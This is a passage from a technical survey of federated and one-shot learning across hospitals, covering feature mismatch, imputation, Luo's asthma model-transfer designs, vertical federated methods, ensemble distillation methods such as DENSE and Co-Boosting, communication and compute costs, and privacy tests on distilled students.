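The simplest remedy is for the source to train a second model on only the features that both hospitals record. In the example, this model would give 70-year-olds a risk of 0.20 at both hospitals. This approach relies on patients with the same shared features being alike in everything else that matters, or on the receiving hospital having enough outcomes to correct the difference. The set of shared features also shrinks as hospitals join. If each hospital independently records 90% of the features on a list, five hospitals have only about 59% of them in common.

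Some mismatches are only differences in naming or format. *FedLLM-Align* (2025) handles these by writing each patient's row as text and using a pretrained language model to turn it into a list of numbers. Columns called "SBP" and "systolic pressure" could then have similar effects without anyone matching them by hand, but the method cannot supply measurements that were never taken. The hospitals use federated averaging to train only a small classifier on these numbers. The tests covered heart disease and bank customers who close their accounts.

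Imputation estimates missing values from the other features. *Fed-ReMasker* (Papathanail, Poursoleymani and colleagues, 2026) studied features that some centres never record. The centres hide some of their recorded values and use federated averaging to train a shared network to reconstruct them. The network learns how creatinine relates to other features from the centres that record it, and the remaining centres use the network to estimate creatinine for their own patients.

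The researchers tested this on six artificial datasets and three real ones, divided among three, five or ten centres. They removed up to 30% of each centre's features but left every feature in at least one centre. When the centres had similar patients, the method had the lowest error of those compared in 96.7% of the tests with entirely missing features. On average, it came within 3.0% of a network trained on pooled data.

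These tests measured how close the imputed values were to the real ones, not whether they led to good predictions of an outcome. In the creatinine example, most 70-year-olds at the source have normal values. If imputation fills in the most likely value, every 70-year-old at the receiving hospital gets "normal" and the label 0.10, which is wrong for both hospitals. If it instead draws the value at random many times, in the proportions seen at the source, the model's predictions average 0.20. Neither approach gives 0.35, because imputation assumes that the features are related in the same way everywhere.

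Papathanail and colleagues did test one setting where this assumption may not hold. They grouped similar patients together, so centres differed in both their patients and the features they lacked. Fed-ReMasker had a lower error than each competing method in at least 35 of the 36 tests with unequal centres, which included this setting. However, a method can have the lowest error of those compared and still give biased estimates.

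The centres exchange weights without added noise or encryption, and there is no formal claim of privacy. They also combine each feature's mean, minimum and range, and a centre's minimum is one patient's actual value.

Hocine, Medjadji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Imputation under Heterogeneous Feature Spaces* that averaging weights transfers little information between groups of features that barely overlap. Their method, FedHF-Impute, builds a shared graph that links statistically related features. If one hospital records creatinine and blood pressure, and another records blood pressure and age, information can pass from age to creatinine through blood pressure, although neither hospital records both age and creatinine. This works only to the extent that blood pressure accounts for the relation between the other two. Papathanail and colleagues note that the tests of FedHF-Impute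 did not measure its error on features a centre had never recorded, which is the hardest case for a receiving hospital.

### Luo's designs for asthma

Gang Luo, a medical informatics researcher, has worked on this problem in asthma care since the 2010s. American health plans and hospitals assign care managers to patients who are likely to need emergency treatment. The service can cost more than $5,000 per patient per year, so programmes usually enrol no more than 3% of patients. The programmes use predictive models to choose these patients.

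In *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management*, Luo, Stone and colleagues (2015) planned to use data from Intermountain Healthcare, the largest health care system in Utah. The dataset had about 400 attributes, the raw entries from which features are made. Few other hospitals would record all of them, so they planned to train models on different combinations of attributes. Another hospital could then choose a model that used only attributes it recorded.

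Luo and Sward (2017), in *A Roadmap for Optimizing Asthma Care Management via Computational Approaches*, made this table of models part of a method for combining several hospitals' knowledge:

1. Every hospital converts its data to a common data model, such as OMOP, which fixes the names, codes and structure of medical data.
2. Each source hospital prepares a table that lists combinations of attributes, with a model trained on each combination.
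3. The receiving hospital finds the model in each table that uses the attributes both hospitals record.
4. It runs these models on its own patients and adds each prediction to the patient's record as a new feature.
5. It trains a final model on the new features, its original features and its own outcomes.

The final model uses the received predictions as inputs rather than labels, so it can correct them. Suppose a source's age-only model gives 70-year-olds a risk of 0.20, but 35% of the receiving hospital's 70-year-olds return. The final model can learn that a received prediction of 0.20 corresponds to a local risk of 0.35. It can also learn to give more weight to one source for children and another for older adults, which a fixed average of the models cannot do. But it needs enough outcomes from the receiving hospital to learn these adjustments. Luo and Sward suggested that a hospital with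 little data should keep all the received predictions and discard most of its original features.

The main weakness of this approach is the size of the table. A complete table has one model for every non-empty combination of features, which means 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 models for ten features and more than a million for 20. Luo and colleagues recognised in 2015 that they could not cover every combination of 400 attributes, and planned to treat them in groups. Ten groups would still require up to 1,023 models, and would help only hospitals that record whole groups. If the hospitals can communicate before training, the source can train just the one model that the receiver needs.

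A large table also weakens privacy, because every model in it depends on the same patients. If the source trained each of 1,023 models separately with differential privacy at ε = 0.01, the simple composition rule would give a total ε of about 10.

*A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* (Luo, 2022) says that the earlier transfer method "is never implemented in computer code" because it did not limit the number of features in the final model, which made the model hard to build for clinical use.

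By then, Luo's group had built separate models for three health care systems: University of Washington Medicine, Intermountain Healthcare and Kaiser Permanente Southern California. Their AUCs were 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82. The models used about 140 features on average, but about 20 of them provided nearly all the predictive power. The group therefore also built a simplified model for each site from its top features. Each simplified model worked about as well as the full model at its own site. At the other sites, its AUC was up to 4.1% lower than that of the full model built there.

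This loss remained after retraining on the new site's data, so it came mainly from the choice of features and not from differences in how patients' features relate to their outcomes. The three sites' lists of top features only partly overlapped.

Luo's second design replaces the table with one model per source. The source hospitals combine their lists of top features, and each trains a model using the features on the combined list. The receiving hospital then adds the models' predictions to its own data, as in the 2017 design. With two sources, the final model would have at most about 40 ordinary features and two received predictions.

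Kaiser Permanente's model used features from insurance claims, which the other two systems did not have. The design removes these features, retrains the model, and makes a new list of top features. If a remaining feature is still unavailable elsewhere, the hospitals skip it. The method again relies on shared features, but it chooses ones that most American hospitals with electronic records already have. It works for hospitals that record much the same things, but a hospital with unusually detailed measurements would have to leave them out of the shared model.

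The hospitals also have to agree on the list before they train, and if a new source added new top features, the others would have to retrain. The 2022 article is a plan and does not test the second design. Luo expected this design to do better than retraining a source's model at the receiving hospital, because a pattern that is rare at one site may be common at another.

Differences between patients also matter within a single hospital. Luo reported that the asthma models performed up to 8% worse for Black patients. The proposed remedy is a second model for the groups on which the main one performs poorly. Each source trains this second model on all its patients, with extra copies of records from those groups, and the receiving hospital again uses the model's predictions as features. Predictions for everyone else still come from the main model, so improving them for one group need not make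 them worse for another.

### Learning from patients whom both hospitals have treated

Two hospitals that record different features may have some patients in common. For these patients, one hospital has the creatinine value and the other has the remaining features. When institutions hold different features of the same people, researchers call the arrangement vertical federated learning. Most of its methods make predictions only for the shared patients.

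Huang, Wang and Han (2023), in *Vertical Federated Knowledge Transfer via Representation Distillation for Healthcare Collaboration Networks*, used the shared patients to improve predictions for the others. Their method, VFedTrans, works as follows:

1. The hospitals identify their shared patients by private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the entries two lists have in common.
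2. Each hospital disguises its table of shared patients by multiplying it by secret random matrices, and sends the result to a server. The server analyses the two disguised tables together. From its answer, the receiving hospital recovers a list of numbers for each shared patient, x_fed, that reflects the features at both hospitals.
3. The receiving hospital trains an encoder, a network that turns a patient's local features x into a similar list, and a decoder that reconstructs the features from it.
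4. It runs the encoder on its remaining patients, adds the output to their features, and trains any kind of model on the result.

In step 3, the loss for a shared patient is

L = L_recons(x) + θ · |Enc(x) − x_fed|

where L_recons is the reconstruction error and θ sets the weight of the second term. For other patients, only the reconstruction error counts. This is distillation with x_fed as the teacher's output, except that it transfers a description of the patient and not a prediction. The receiving hospital can therefore use the encoder for a new task without contacting the other hospital again.

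The table gives the accuracy of random forests trained with and without the encoder's output.

| Dataset | Local features only | With VFedTrans |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care records (MIMIC-III) | 77.15% | 79.10% |
| Breast | 91.00% | 92.53% |
| Gene activity (RNA-Seq) | 95.24% | 96.35% |
| Movement recordings (HAPT) | 92.67% | 93.41% |

The gains are small. With neural networks instead of random forests, three of the four gains were below half a percentage point and smaller than the reported variation in the results. VFedTrans helped more when the receiving hospital had few features of its own or when the hospitals had more patients in common. With several hospitals, the receiving hospital repeats the exchange with each one, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of hospitals.

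The encoder's only input is the patient's local features, so it cannot identify which 70-year-olds have raised creatinine if nothing else in their local records indicates it. The method also assumes that the shared patients resemble the rest, but people who attend two hospitals may be sicker than those who attend one, and their creatinine may vary differently with age.

This approach exposes more about individuals than exchanging models does. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, calls the privacy exposure severe compared with methods for institutions that record the same features. Private set intersection itself reveals to each hospital which of its patients the other has treated. If one is an HIV clinic, the other learns with certainty which of its own patients have been treated there, which a membership inference attack could only estimate.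 The receiving hospital also gets numbers that depend on each shared patient's private records at the other hospital.

*SiloFuse* (Shankar, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) used shared patients to generate synthetic rows that contain every institution's features. Each institution trains its own encoder and decoder and sends its encoded rows once to a coordinator. The coordinator joins the rows that belong to the same person and trains a diffusion model on them. This kind of model learns to generate data by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. The coordinator uses the model to generate new encoded rows, then sends each institution its part of every row to decode into its own features.

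In the creatinine example, the joined synthetic rows would contain both age and creatinine, in the proportions found among the shared patients. The receiving hospital could use these rows to work out the right label for a 70-year-old, again provided the shared patients are typical.

Shankar and colleagues tested SiloFuse on nine standard tables, each with its columns divided among four institutions, so every institution had some data on every person. Models trained on SiloFuse's synthetic rows performed between 64.2% and 97.2% as well as models trained on real rows. On each table, the figure was within ten percentage points of that for a similar generator trained on the undivided data.

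The researchers also proved that the coordinator cannot reconstruct the original rows from the encoded ones alone, but only in the sense that a coordinator who knows nothing about the encoder cannot be certain which input produced a given code. The proof does not rule out good guesses. In SiloFuse, the coordinator is one of the institutions and could use its own features for the same people to guess related features at the other institutions.

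The proof also does not apply once the institutions share their decoded synthetic features. Shankar and colleagues tested the privacy of shared features with three kinds of attack, which tried to single out individuals, link records and infer hidden attributes. They averaged the results into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most private. SiloFuse scored between 55.9 and 93.2, usually higher than the generators trained on undivided data. But an average can hide an attack that succeeds against a few people. The institutions can avoid this risk by not sharing their synthetic features, but then the receiving hospital gets no creatinine values and has to train its model jointly with the hospital that has them.

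## Combining many institutions' models, and the cost, from 2019

A hospital that receives models from many others has to combine them into one student model. In 2019, Guha and colleagues averaged the models' predictions on proxy data, and FedDF used unlabelled images from another source. If no suitable inputs exist, the hospital has to generate them from the models. *DENSE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did this by training one generator against all the models at once.

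### One generator for many teachers

In DENSE, each institution trains a model on its own records and sends it once to a hub, which may be a server or one of the institutions. The hub starts with an untrained generator and an untrained student, and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of random noise and gives each item a random target class.
2. The generator turns the noise into synthetic instances. Every received model scores them, and the hub averages the scores.
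3. The hub adjusts the generator to reduce a loss based on these scores. It does this 30 times for each batch.
4. It trains the student to match the averaged scores on the finished batch.

If the n received models are f₁ to fₙ, the averaged score for an instance x̂ is

D(x̂) = (1/n) Σₖ fₖ(x̂)

and the generator's loss is

CE(y, D(x̂)) + λ₁ · L_BN + λ₂ · L_div

The cross-entropy term trains the generator to produce instances that the ensemble assigns to their target class y. L_BN pushes the instances' statistics towards the batch-normalisation statistics stored in the models, as in DeepInversion, but averages the mismatch over all the models. L_div is −KL(D(x̂) ‖ S(x̂)), where S is the student, if the ensemble and the student choose different top classes, and zero if they agree. It rewards the generator for instances that lie between the two decision boundaries, where the student can still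 learn from the ensemble.

As in other kinds of distillation, the models can have different designs. In a test with five different networks on CIFAR-10, the best single network classified 59.96% of test images correctly, and the DENSE student classified 67.42% correctly.

Zhang and colleagues simulated institutions by dividing image collections unevenly. For each class, they drew the institutions' shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 0.5 the shares are moderately uneven, while at α = 0.1 one institution often gets most of a class. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five institutions and one exchange.

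| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 23.93% | 27.72% | 43.67% |
| FedDF | 40.58% | 46.78% | 53.56% |
| DAFL, applied to the ensemble | 47.34% | 53.89% | 58.59% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion, applied to the ensemble | 48.59% | 54.68% | 59.34% |
| DENSE | 50.26% | 59.76% | 62.19% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise an improvement of 5.08 percentage points over the next best method, which is the largest of the three. Other researchers later repeated the comparison with ten institutions, a smaller network and α = 0.1. DENSE scored 47.80%, only 0.61 points above Adaptive DeepInversion. FedDF did better than both at 49.63%, but it used real images.

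At α = 0.5, the full loss gave 62.19% accuracy, while the cross-entropy term alone gave 53.12%. Removing only L_div lowered accuracy to 59.18%, and removing only L_BN lowered it to 61.05%. Matching the stored statistics helped far more when Yin and colleagues inverted a single network. With several institutions, each model's statistics describe different records, so one batch may be unable to match them all.

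### Teachers that have never seen a class

Institutions can differ in how many records they have, in what the records of a given class look like, and in how common each class is. The survey *One-shot Federated Learning Methods* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls these differences quantity skew, feature skew and label skew. Label skew especially harms an averaged ensemble.

Each training step raises the score of the true label and lowers the scores of the others. If a hospital has never recorded a planned visit, its training only lowers the score for planned visits. The model then predicts with high confidence that no patient will return for one, although its training data included no such patients.

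Suppose hospital A has recorded all three outcomes, while hospitals B and C have recorded no planned visits. Their models score a patient who will in fact return for a planned visit:

| | No return | Planned visit | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| Hospital C | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| Plain average | 2.67 | −3.00 | 0.67 |
| Average with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
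| Each class averaged over hospitals that have recorded it | 2.67 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

The plain average gives the wrong label, and so would a majority vote, by two to one. Synthetic "planned visit" instances may also look nothing like real patients, because the generator has to find inputs for which A's score outweighs the two strongly negative ones.

Giving hospital A more weight corrects the label. In *Enhancing One-Shot Federated Learning Through Data and Ensemble Co-Boosting*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the hub learn the weights from the synthetic instances. Each instance has a target class, so the hub can calculate whether giving a model slightly more weight would bring the ensemble's answer closer to that class. After each batch, the hub moves every model's weight by a small fixed step in the direction that improves the answer.

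Co-Boosting also makes the instances harder. The generator's loss gives more importance to instances that are difficult for the ensemble, and the hub then alters each finished instance slightly in a random direction that changes the ensemble's scores. These instances improve the ensemble's weights, and the reweighted ensemble guides the generator in the next batch.

In one experiment, ten institutions each had images from only a few of CIFAR-10's ten classes:

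| Classes per institution | Averaging the weights | DENSE | Co-Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.15% | 23.85% | 36.37% |
| 3 | 26.47% | 38.14% | 53.91% |
| 4 | 33.78% | 51.53% | 58.00% |
| 5 | 35.95% | 56.79% | 62.52% |

The harder instances improved the student's accuracy more than the learned weights did. In a test at α = 0.05, learning the weights alone raised it from 39.72% to 41.45%. The two changes to the instances raised it to 44.36%, and all the changes together raised it to 47.20%.

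Weighting each model by its number of records is simpler, and helps when institutions differ greatly in size. In the most unequal of three such tests, a plain average of the models scored 37.88%, an average weighted by size 47.52%, and Co-Boosting's ensemble 55.27%. But weighting by size doesn't account for a large hospital that has no records of a class. Dai and colleagues also found that weights learned from synthetic instances were worse than weights learned from real ones. This is partly because the ensemble that needs correcting also determines what the synthetic instances look like.

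Co-Boosting gives each model a single weight for all classes. If hospital A's model is better on planned visits and hospital B's is better on emergencies, no single pair of weights suits both classes. The weighting in the last row of the example avoids this problem, but the hub would have to know which outcomes each hospital has recorded.

*Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the models' predictions. In its method, FedOL, institutions keep their models and send only predictions for a public unlabelled dataset. For each model, the hub averages the probability it gives each class across the dataset. A model trained without any planned visits gives that class almost no probability on any input, so its vote on planned visits gets almost no weight. Each model votes +1 for its top class and −1 for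 the others, and at first the hub counts only its most confident predictions. As the student improves, the hub includes the student's votes and accepts less confident predictions.

A source can also reduce the problem before it sends its model. Zhang and colleagues retrained the institutions' models with LDAM, a loss function that enforces a larger margin for rare classes. At α = 0.1, this raised the DENSE student's accuracy from 50.26% to 57.24%. LDAM helps with rare classes, but not with classes missing from a model's training data.

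### Voting in two stages

*Practical One-Shot Federated Learning for Cross-Silo Setting* (Li, He and Song, 2020) introduced FedKT, which adapts PATE to separate institutions. Each institution trains a student by running PATE on its own records and a shared set of public inputs, with five teachers and no noise. It then repeats this with a different division of the records and sends both students to the hub.

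The hub has all the students vote on the public inputs and trains a final model on the winning labels. An institution's votes on an input count only if its students agree. If one of a hospital's students predicts "emergency" and the other "no return", the hub ignores both for that patient. This removes some unreliable votes, but two students trained on data with no planned visits will agree on a wrong answer for a patient who has one.

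FedKT works with any classifier, including the decision trees on which inversion fails. Li and colleagues tested it on Adult, a standard table of census records, with 50 institutions using random forests. The final model was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the institutions' own models. Running PATE without noise on the pooled records gave 83.5%. On handwritten digits with ten institutions, FedKT scored 90.5%, FedDF with a single exchange 83.8%, and the institutions' own networks 69.0%.

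The public inputs in these tests came from the same collections as the private ones. Using only a fifth of the public inputs lowered FedKT's accuracy by about one percentage point on the digits and hardly at all on the census table. The institutions or the hub can also add noise to the votes, as in PATE.

### Sending decoders instead of classifiers

A generator can learn to produce good examples of a class from that class's data alone, so label skew matters less if institutions send generators. *Data-Free One-Shot Federated Learning Under Very High Statistical Heterogeneity* (2023) introduced FedCVAE, which uses conditional variational autoencoders. Their decoders reconstruct a record from its encoded numbers and its label. Each institution sends its decoder and its label counts. The hub feeds random numbers and chosen labels into the decoders and trains a classifier on the records they produce.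 In a second version, the hub first distils all the decoders into one. With the strongest label skew, both versions typically more than doubled the accuracy of earlier methods.

Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *FedMHO* that decoders can be better than weak classifiers because a small decoder's images are blurred but usually have the right labels, whereas a poor classifier mislabels everyone's instances. In a test of distillation methods on handwritten characters, leaving out the small classifiers slightly improved the final model, even though this also left out everything learned from those participants' data. Yao and colleagues therefore have participants with powerful computers send classifiers and the others send decoders. The hub averages the classifiers' weights to get a starting model, then trains it on the decoders' instances. This raised average accuracy by 5.17% over the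 best earlier method, or by 8.35% when the hub also used distillation from the classifiers to keep the model from forgetting what they had learned.

*FederatedFactory* (Moleri, Internò and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which each institution has records of only one class. A classifier trained on one class can give the same answer every time, and combining such classifiers by standard methods gave 11.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to guessing. When the institutions sent diffusion models instead, a classifier trained on images those models generated reached 90.57%. On photographs of skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.473 to 0.906.

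The institutions can also exchange generators without a hub. Each then trains a classifier on its own real records and on synthetic instances of the other classes. If an institution withdraws, the others delete its generator and have to retrain any classifier that learned from the generator's output.

Moleri and colleagues also prove a bound for this extreme case. Let εₖ be the KL divergence between institution k's real records and its generator's output, πₖ its share of all records, and B the largest possible loss on one record. The classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier for the pooled records by at most

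2B · √(½ Σₖ πₖ εₖ)

The sum is a weighted average, so adding institutions does not by itself weaken the bound. But the bound is loose. Even if every εₖ is only 0.02, it allows an extra loss of 0.2B, a fifth of the maximum. Institutions with few records will also tend to have worse generators.

Every institution has to train a diffusion model, which takes much more computation than training a classifier. The diffusion model may also memorise private records, whereas the generator in DENSE never processes real ones. However, the hub in DENSE still holds every institution's classifier.

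### What n institutions have to compute

If n institutions exchange models directly, each sends its model to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) transfers. With a hub, each sends its model once and gets one student model back, which makes 2n transfers. For 50 hospitals, direct exchange takes 2,450 transfers and a hub takes 100. Direct exchange could also require a legal agreement for each of the 1,225 pairs of hospitals, while a hub would need 50 agreements.

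Suppose each model yields M synthetic instances, and every model labels all of them. A hub with n models has nM instances and needs n predictions for each, or n²M in total. If the institutions exchange models directly and each repeats the work for the n − 1 models it received, each needs (n − 1)²M predictions, which makes n(n − 1)²M altogether. With M = 10,000:

| | Formula | 5 institutions | 50 institutions |
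|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies in a direct exchange | n(n − 1) | 20 | 2,450 |
| Predictions at a hub | n²M | 250,000 | 25,000,000 |
| Predictions if every receiver repeats the work | n(n − 1)²M | 800,000 | 1,200,500,000 |

Increasing the number of institutions tenfold multiplies the number of predictions by 100 with a hub and by about 1,500 without one. Labelling is still practical. If a computer makes 10,000 predictions per second, the hub finishes in 42 minutes. Without a hub, 50 institutions working in parallel each take about 40 minutes.

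Making the instances can take much more computing time. DeepInversion took 42.1 GPU-hours for one CIFAR-10 teacher in Fang and colleagues' comparison. At that rate, a hub would need about 2,100 GPU-hours to invert 50 models, and 50 receivers that each invert 49 models would need about 103,000 in total. The fastest version of FastDFKD, at 0.14 GPU-hours per model, would reduce the receivers' total to 343 GPU-hours. Each source could also invert its own model once and send the instances with the weights, so that receivers don't have to repeat the work.

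The number of predictions grows with the square of n only because every model adds its own instances. If the hub fixes the total number of instances at 50,000, it needs 50,000n predictions, or 250,000 for five institutions and 2.5 million for 50.

DENSE's computation also grows linearly with the number of institutions, because all the models share one generator. For each batch, the hub runs every model 30 times to train the generator and once to label the finished instances. With n institutions, that is 31n model runs per batch, or 155 for five institutions and 1,550 for 50. The generator steps also need derivatives through every model, which roughly doubles their computation. The published algorithm uses 200 batches of 128 instances, so it needs about 794,000n predictions, or about 40 million for 50 institutions. Labelling separate sets of 10,000 needs fewer predictions until there are about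 80 institutions, but that count leaves out the computation needed to make the instances.

The two approaches differ more when one institution updates its model. With separate sets, the hub discards that institution's instances and labels. The new model labels the other (n − 1)M instances, and all n models label the institution's M new ones, for a total of (2n − 1)M predictions. For 50 institutions this is 990,000 predictions, compared with 25 million for starting again. The hub then retrains the student.

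In DENSE, changing one model changes the average on every instance, and the generator was trained against the old average. The hub therefore has to retrain both the generator and the student. It can start from their existing weights, but it still has to run all n models on every batch. If 50 hospitals each update their model once a year, the hub has to retrain about once a week, unless it handles several updates together.

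### What they have to send

Li and colleagues compare FedKT's communication with that of federated averaging. For n institutions and a model with W weights, federated averaging transmits 2nWr numbers over r rounds, because each institution both sends and receives the weights in every round. In FedKT, the institutions send nsW numbers to the hub, where s is the number of students per institution. With two students per institution, FedKT transmits as much as a single round of federated averaging.

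The next table compares more options, using the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 weights from McMahan and colleagues' experiments. It counts only what the institutions send, not what they receive.

| What each institution sends | Total for 5 institutions | Total for 50 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to a server, in 50 rounds | 416 million numbers | 4.16 billion |
| Weights to every other institution, once | 33 million | 4.08 billion |
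| Weights to a hub, once | 8.3 million | 83 million |
| 10,000 synthetic images with soft labels | 40 million | 397 million |
| Soft labels for 10,000 proxy images | 0.5 million | 5 million |
| Per-class statistics, explained below | 0.34 million | 3.4 million |

With 50 institutions, one direct exchange sends almost as much data as 50 rounds of federated averaging. A file of finished synthetic images contains more numbers than this network has weights, although a pixel usually takes less storage than a weight. Hospital tables contain fewer numbers than the network has weights. For example, 10,000 rows with 20 features and three outcome probabilities contain 230,000 numbers.

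The largest total in the table is about 17 gigabytes, which 50 hospitals could easily send. The number of rounds probably matters more for them than the amount of data, because every hospital has to be available in each round.

A single round gives lower accuracy than several. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the DENSE exchange on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, accuracy rose from 63.89% after one round to 71.16% after two and 76.01% after five. FedKT can also provide the starting model for later rounds. Li and colleagues reached 87% accuracy in about 11 rounds this way, while the other methods needed at least 32.

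An institution that sends finished synthetic data can choose how much to send. *Using Synthetic Data to Mitigate Unfairness and Preserve Privacy* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2024) lets each institution set the number of rows and the mix of labels and demographic groups. The institution optimises the rows so that a model trained on them makes accurate predictions for the institution's real records and treats the groups similarly. It then trains a differentially private generator on these rows and sends only the generator's output.

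Dataset distillation keeps files very small by optimising a few artificial instances so that training on them has much the same effect as training on all the records. However, *Feature-Aware One-Shot Federated Learning via Hierarchical Token Sequences* (2026) notes that these instances often fail to represent the full complexity of the original data. *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication* (2024) describes a method that sends compressed synthetic images with soft labels from the institution's own model. Each compressed image starts as an encoding of a real one, so the method's privacy depends on how far later steps move it from that image.

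### Sending per-class statistics

In the least demanding option in the table, institutions send no trained model. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (Turazza, Picone and Mamei, 2026) instead uses sums and counts for each class, as Hoefler and colleagues do. Every institution runs its records through the same pretrained network, and a public random matrix shortens the output for each record to a list of k numbers, x. For each class c, the institution sends the number of records, N_c, and the sum of their lists, A_c. It also sends B, the sum of x·xᵀ over all its records, which captures how the numbers vary together.

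The hub adds up the contributions of all the institutions and calculates each class's mean and a shared covariance:

μ_c = A_c / N_c

Σ = (B − Σ_c N_c μ_c μ_cᵀ) / (N − C)

where N is the total number of records and C the number of classes. If the lists in each class follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the best classifier has a known formula, called linear discriminant analysis. The hub doesn't have to train anything.

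The result is the same however the records are divided among the hospitals. Suppose one hospital has two emergency patients with the values 2 and 4, and another has one with the value 9. The sums are 6 and 9 and the counts are 2 and 1, so the mean is 15 / 3 = 5, the same as if the hospitals had pooled their records. Averaging the hospitals' own means, 3 and 9, would give 6. A hospital with no planned visits adds zero to the sum and the count for that class, so it doesn't change the mean.

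The next table gives accuracies on two datasets. Turazza and colleagues took the DENSE and Co-Boosting results from earlier work that reported the same set-up.

| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | House numbers, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENSE | 31.26% | 62.42% | 77.44% |
| Co-Boosting | 44.37% | 67.43% | 84.65% |
| Per-class statistics | 86.05% | 86.05% | 62.16% |
| Federated averaging, 10 rounds | 64.13% | 82.62% | 80.73% |
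| Federated averaging, 50 rounds | 77.42% | 91.52% | 92.13% |

The statistics did very well on CIFAR-10, partly because the pretrained network had learned from ImageNet's photographs of similar objects. At α = 0.5, they did much worse than DENSE on house numbers, which look quite different from those photographs. Moleri and colleagues argue that this problem makes general-purpose pretrained models unreliable for medical diagnosis, where they may discard the rare details that matter most.

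A hospital could also apply the method directly to tabular data, using the recorded features in place of the network's output. With three outcomes and 20 features, it would send only 463 numbers. The resulting model would be the same as a linear discriminant analysis of the pooled records, but it could not represent a risk that rises only when two features are high together.

Updating also takes little work, because the institution sends only the difference between its new and old sums, and the hub adds it to the total. But if a class contains only one patient, the sum for that class is that patient's data. Turazza and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics can leak information when there are few records, and recommend secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that lets the hub see only the totals across all institutions.

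*Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) returns to synthetic images but requires equally little of the institutions. Each institution runs its images through a fixed network and sends the hub a compact summary and a score for how concentrated they are. The hub uses these to steer a pretrained diffusion model, filters the generated images and trains a classifier on them. The method again depends on a pretrained model that can represent the institutions' images.

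### Accuracy as institutions join

Three groups of researchers have tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of institutions. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.5 and Dai and colleagues α = 0.1, so their figures for DENSE differ.

| Institutions | DENSE (Zhang and colleagues) | DENSE (Dai and colleagues) | Co-Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.19% | 50.53% | 54.29% |
| 10 | 61.42% | 47.80% | 57.09% |
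| 20 | 52.71% | 38.86% | 49.56% |
| 50 | 48.47% | 28.51% | 42.29% |
| 100 | 43.28% | not tested | not tested |

Learned weights slow the decline in accuracy but do not stop it. With per-class statistics, accuracy stayed the same when Turazza and colleagues divided the images among 50 and then 100 institutions, as the mathematics predicts.

All these tests split the same images among the institutions. Each institution has 10,000 images on average when there are five institutions and 500 when there are 100, so the teachers get weaker as their number grows. When a new hospital joins a real federation, it brings additional patients, and the existing teachers stay as good as they were. The experiments therefore show the effect of dividing data more finely, but provide little evidence about whether a federation gains or loses when it grows.

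*The More, the Better?* (Drichel, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) used data from organisations that really are separate: two universities, an association of universities and a large company. The task was to recognise the machine-generated domain names that malware looks up to find its controller. Examples of such names are public, but the harmless lookups in each organisation's network are private. Federated learning helped, as did sharing the part of a neural network that extracts features, and collaboration reduced false alarms by up to 51.7%. But four variants based on ensembles or teacher-student training did worse than the baseline. Perhaps models trained on one organisation's data misclassified harmless names from another as malicious, and student models learned these errors from their teachers.

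### Merging the weights

The hub can avoid synthetic instances by merging the models' weights, but plain averaging after one exchange works badly. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the averaged network reached at most 34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was less accurate than every institution's own network.

FedMA, one of the better methods that Liu and colleagues review, corrects for separately trained networks having similar units in different positions. It works layer by layer, matching units that extract similar features and averaging only the matched ones. FedFisher and FedLPA instead estimate how much each weight matters to each institution's model. If changing a weight would badly damage hospital A's predictions but hardly affect hospital B's, the merged value stays close to A's.

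Methods that merge models' weights need no proxy data and usually come with proofs of convergence, but they require compatible architectures. In Li and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an early matching method, PFNM, reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for plain averaging and 90.5% for FedKT, which had public images to learn from. Decision trees can't be merged this way because they have no weights to match.

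## Tests of whether the student reveals the teacher's records, from 2023

Many of the schemes described so far depend on the assumption that a student cannot reveal records it has never seen. Shafee and colleagues argued this in 2019 for students that learn from public inputs. Other researchers have applied the same argument to synthetic inputs, which often look nothing like the private records. Since 2023, several groups have tested the assumption by running membership inference attacks on distilled students.

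### Who can see the teacher

Suppose hospital A sends its model to hospital B, which distils it and passes the student to clinic C. Hospital B has the teacher's weights, so it can run the teacher on the record of anyone it suspects was A's patient and inspect the network's internal values. B still has this access after distilling the student, and so would anyone who stole B's files. Clinic C has only the student, so distillation might protect A's patients from C, but not from B.

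A hub that collects models from many institutions is in B's position towards each of them. A server that collects only predictions on proxy data, as in FedMD, receives less information than B, but Shi and colleagues showed that those predictions are enough for membership inference.

Nearly all the experiments below test attacks on the student alone, so they measure what C could learn. The success rate of an attack on the teacher measures what B could learn.

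### Ordinary records in a student that never saw them

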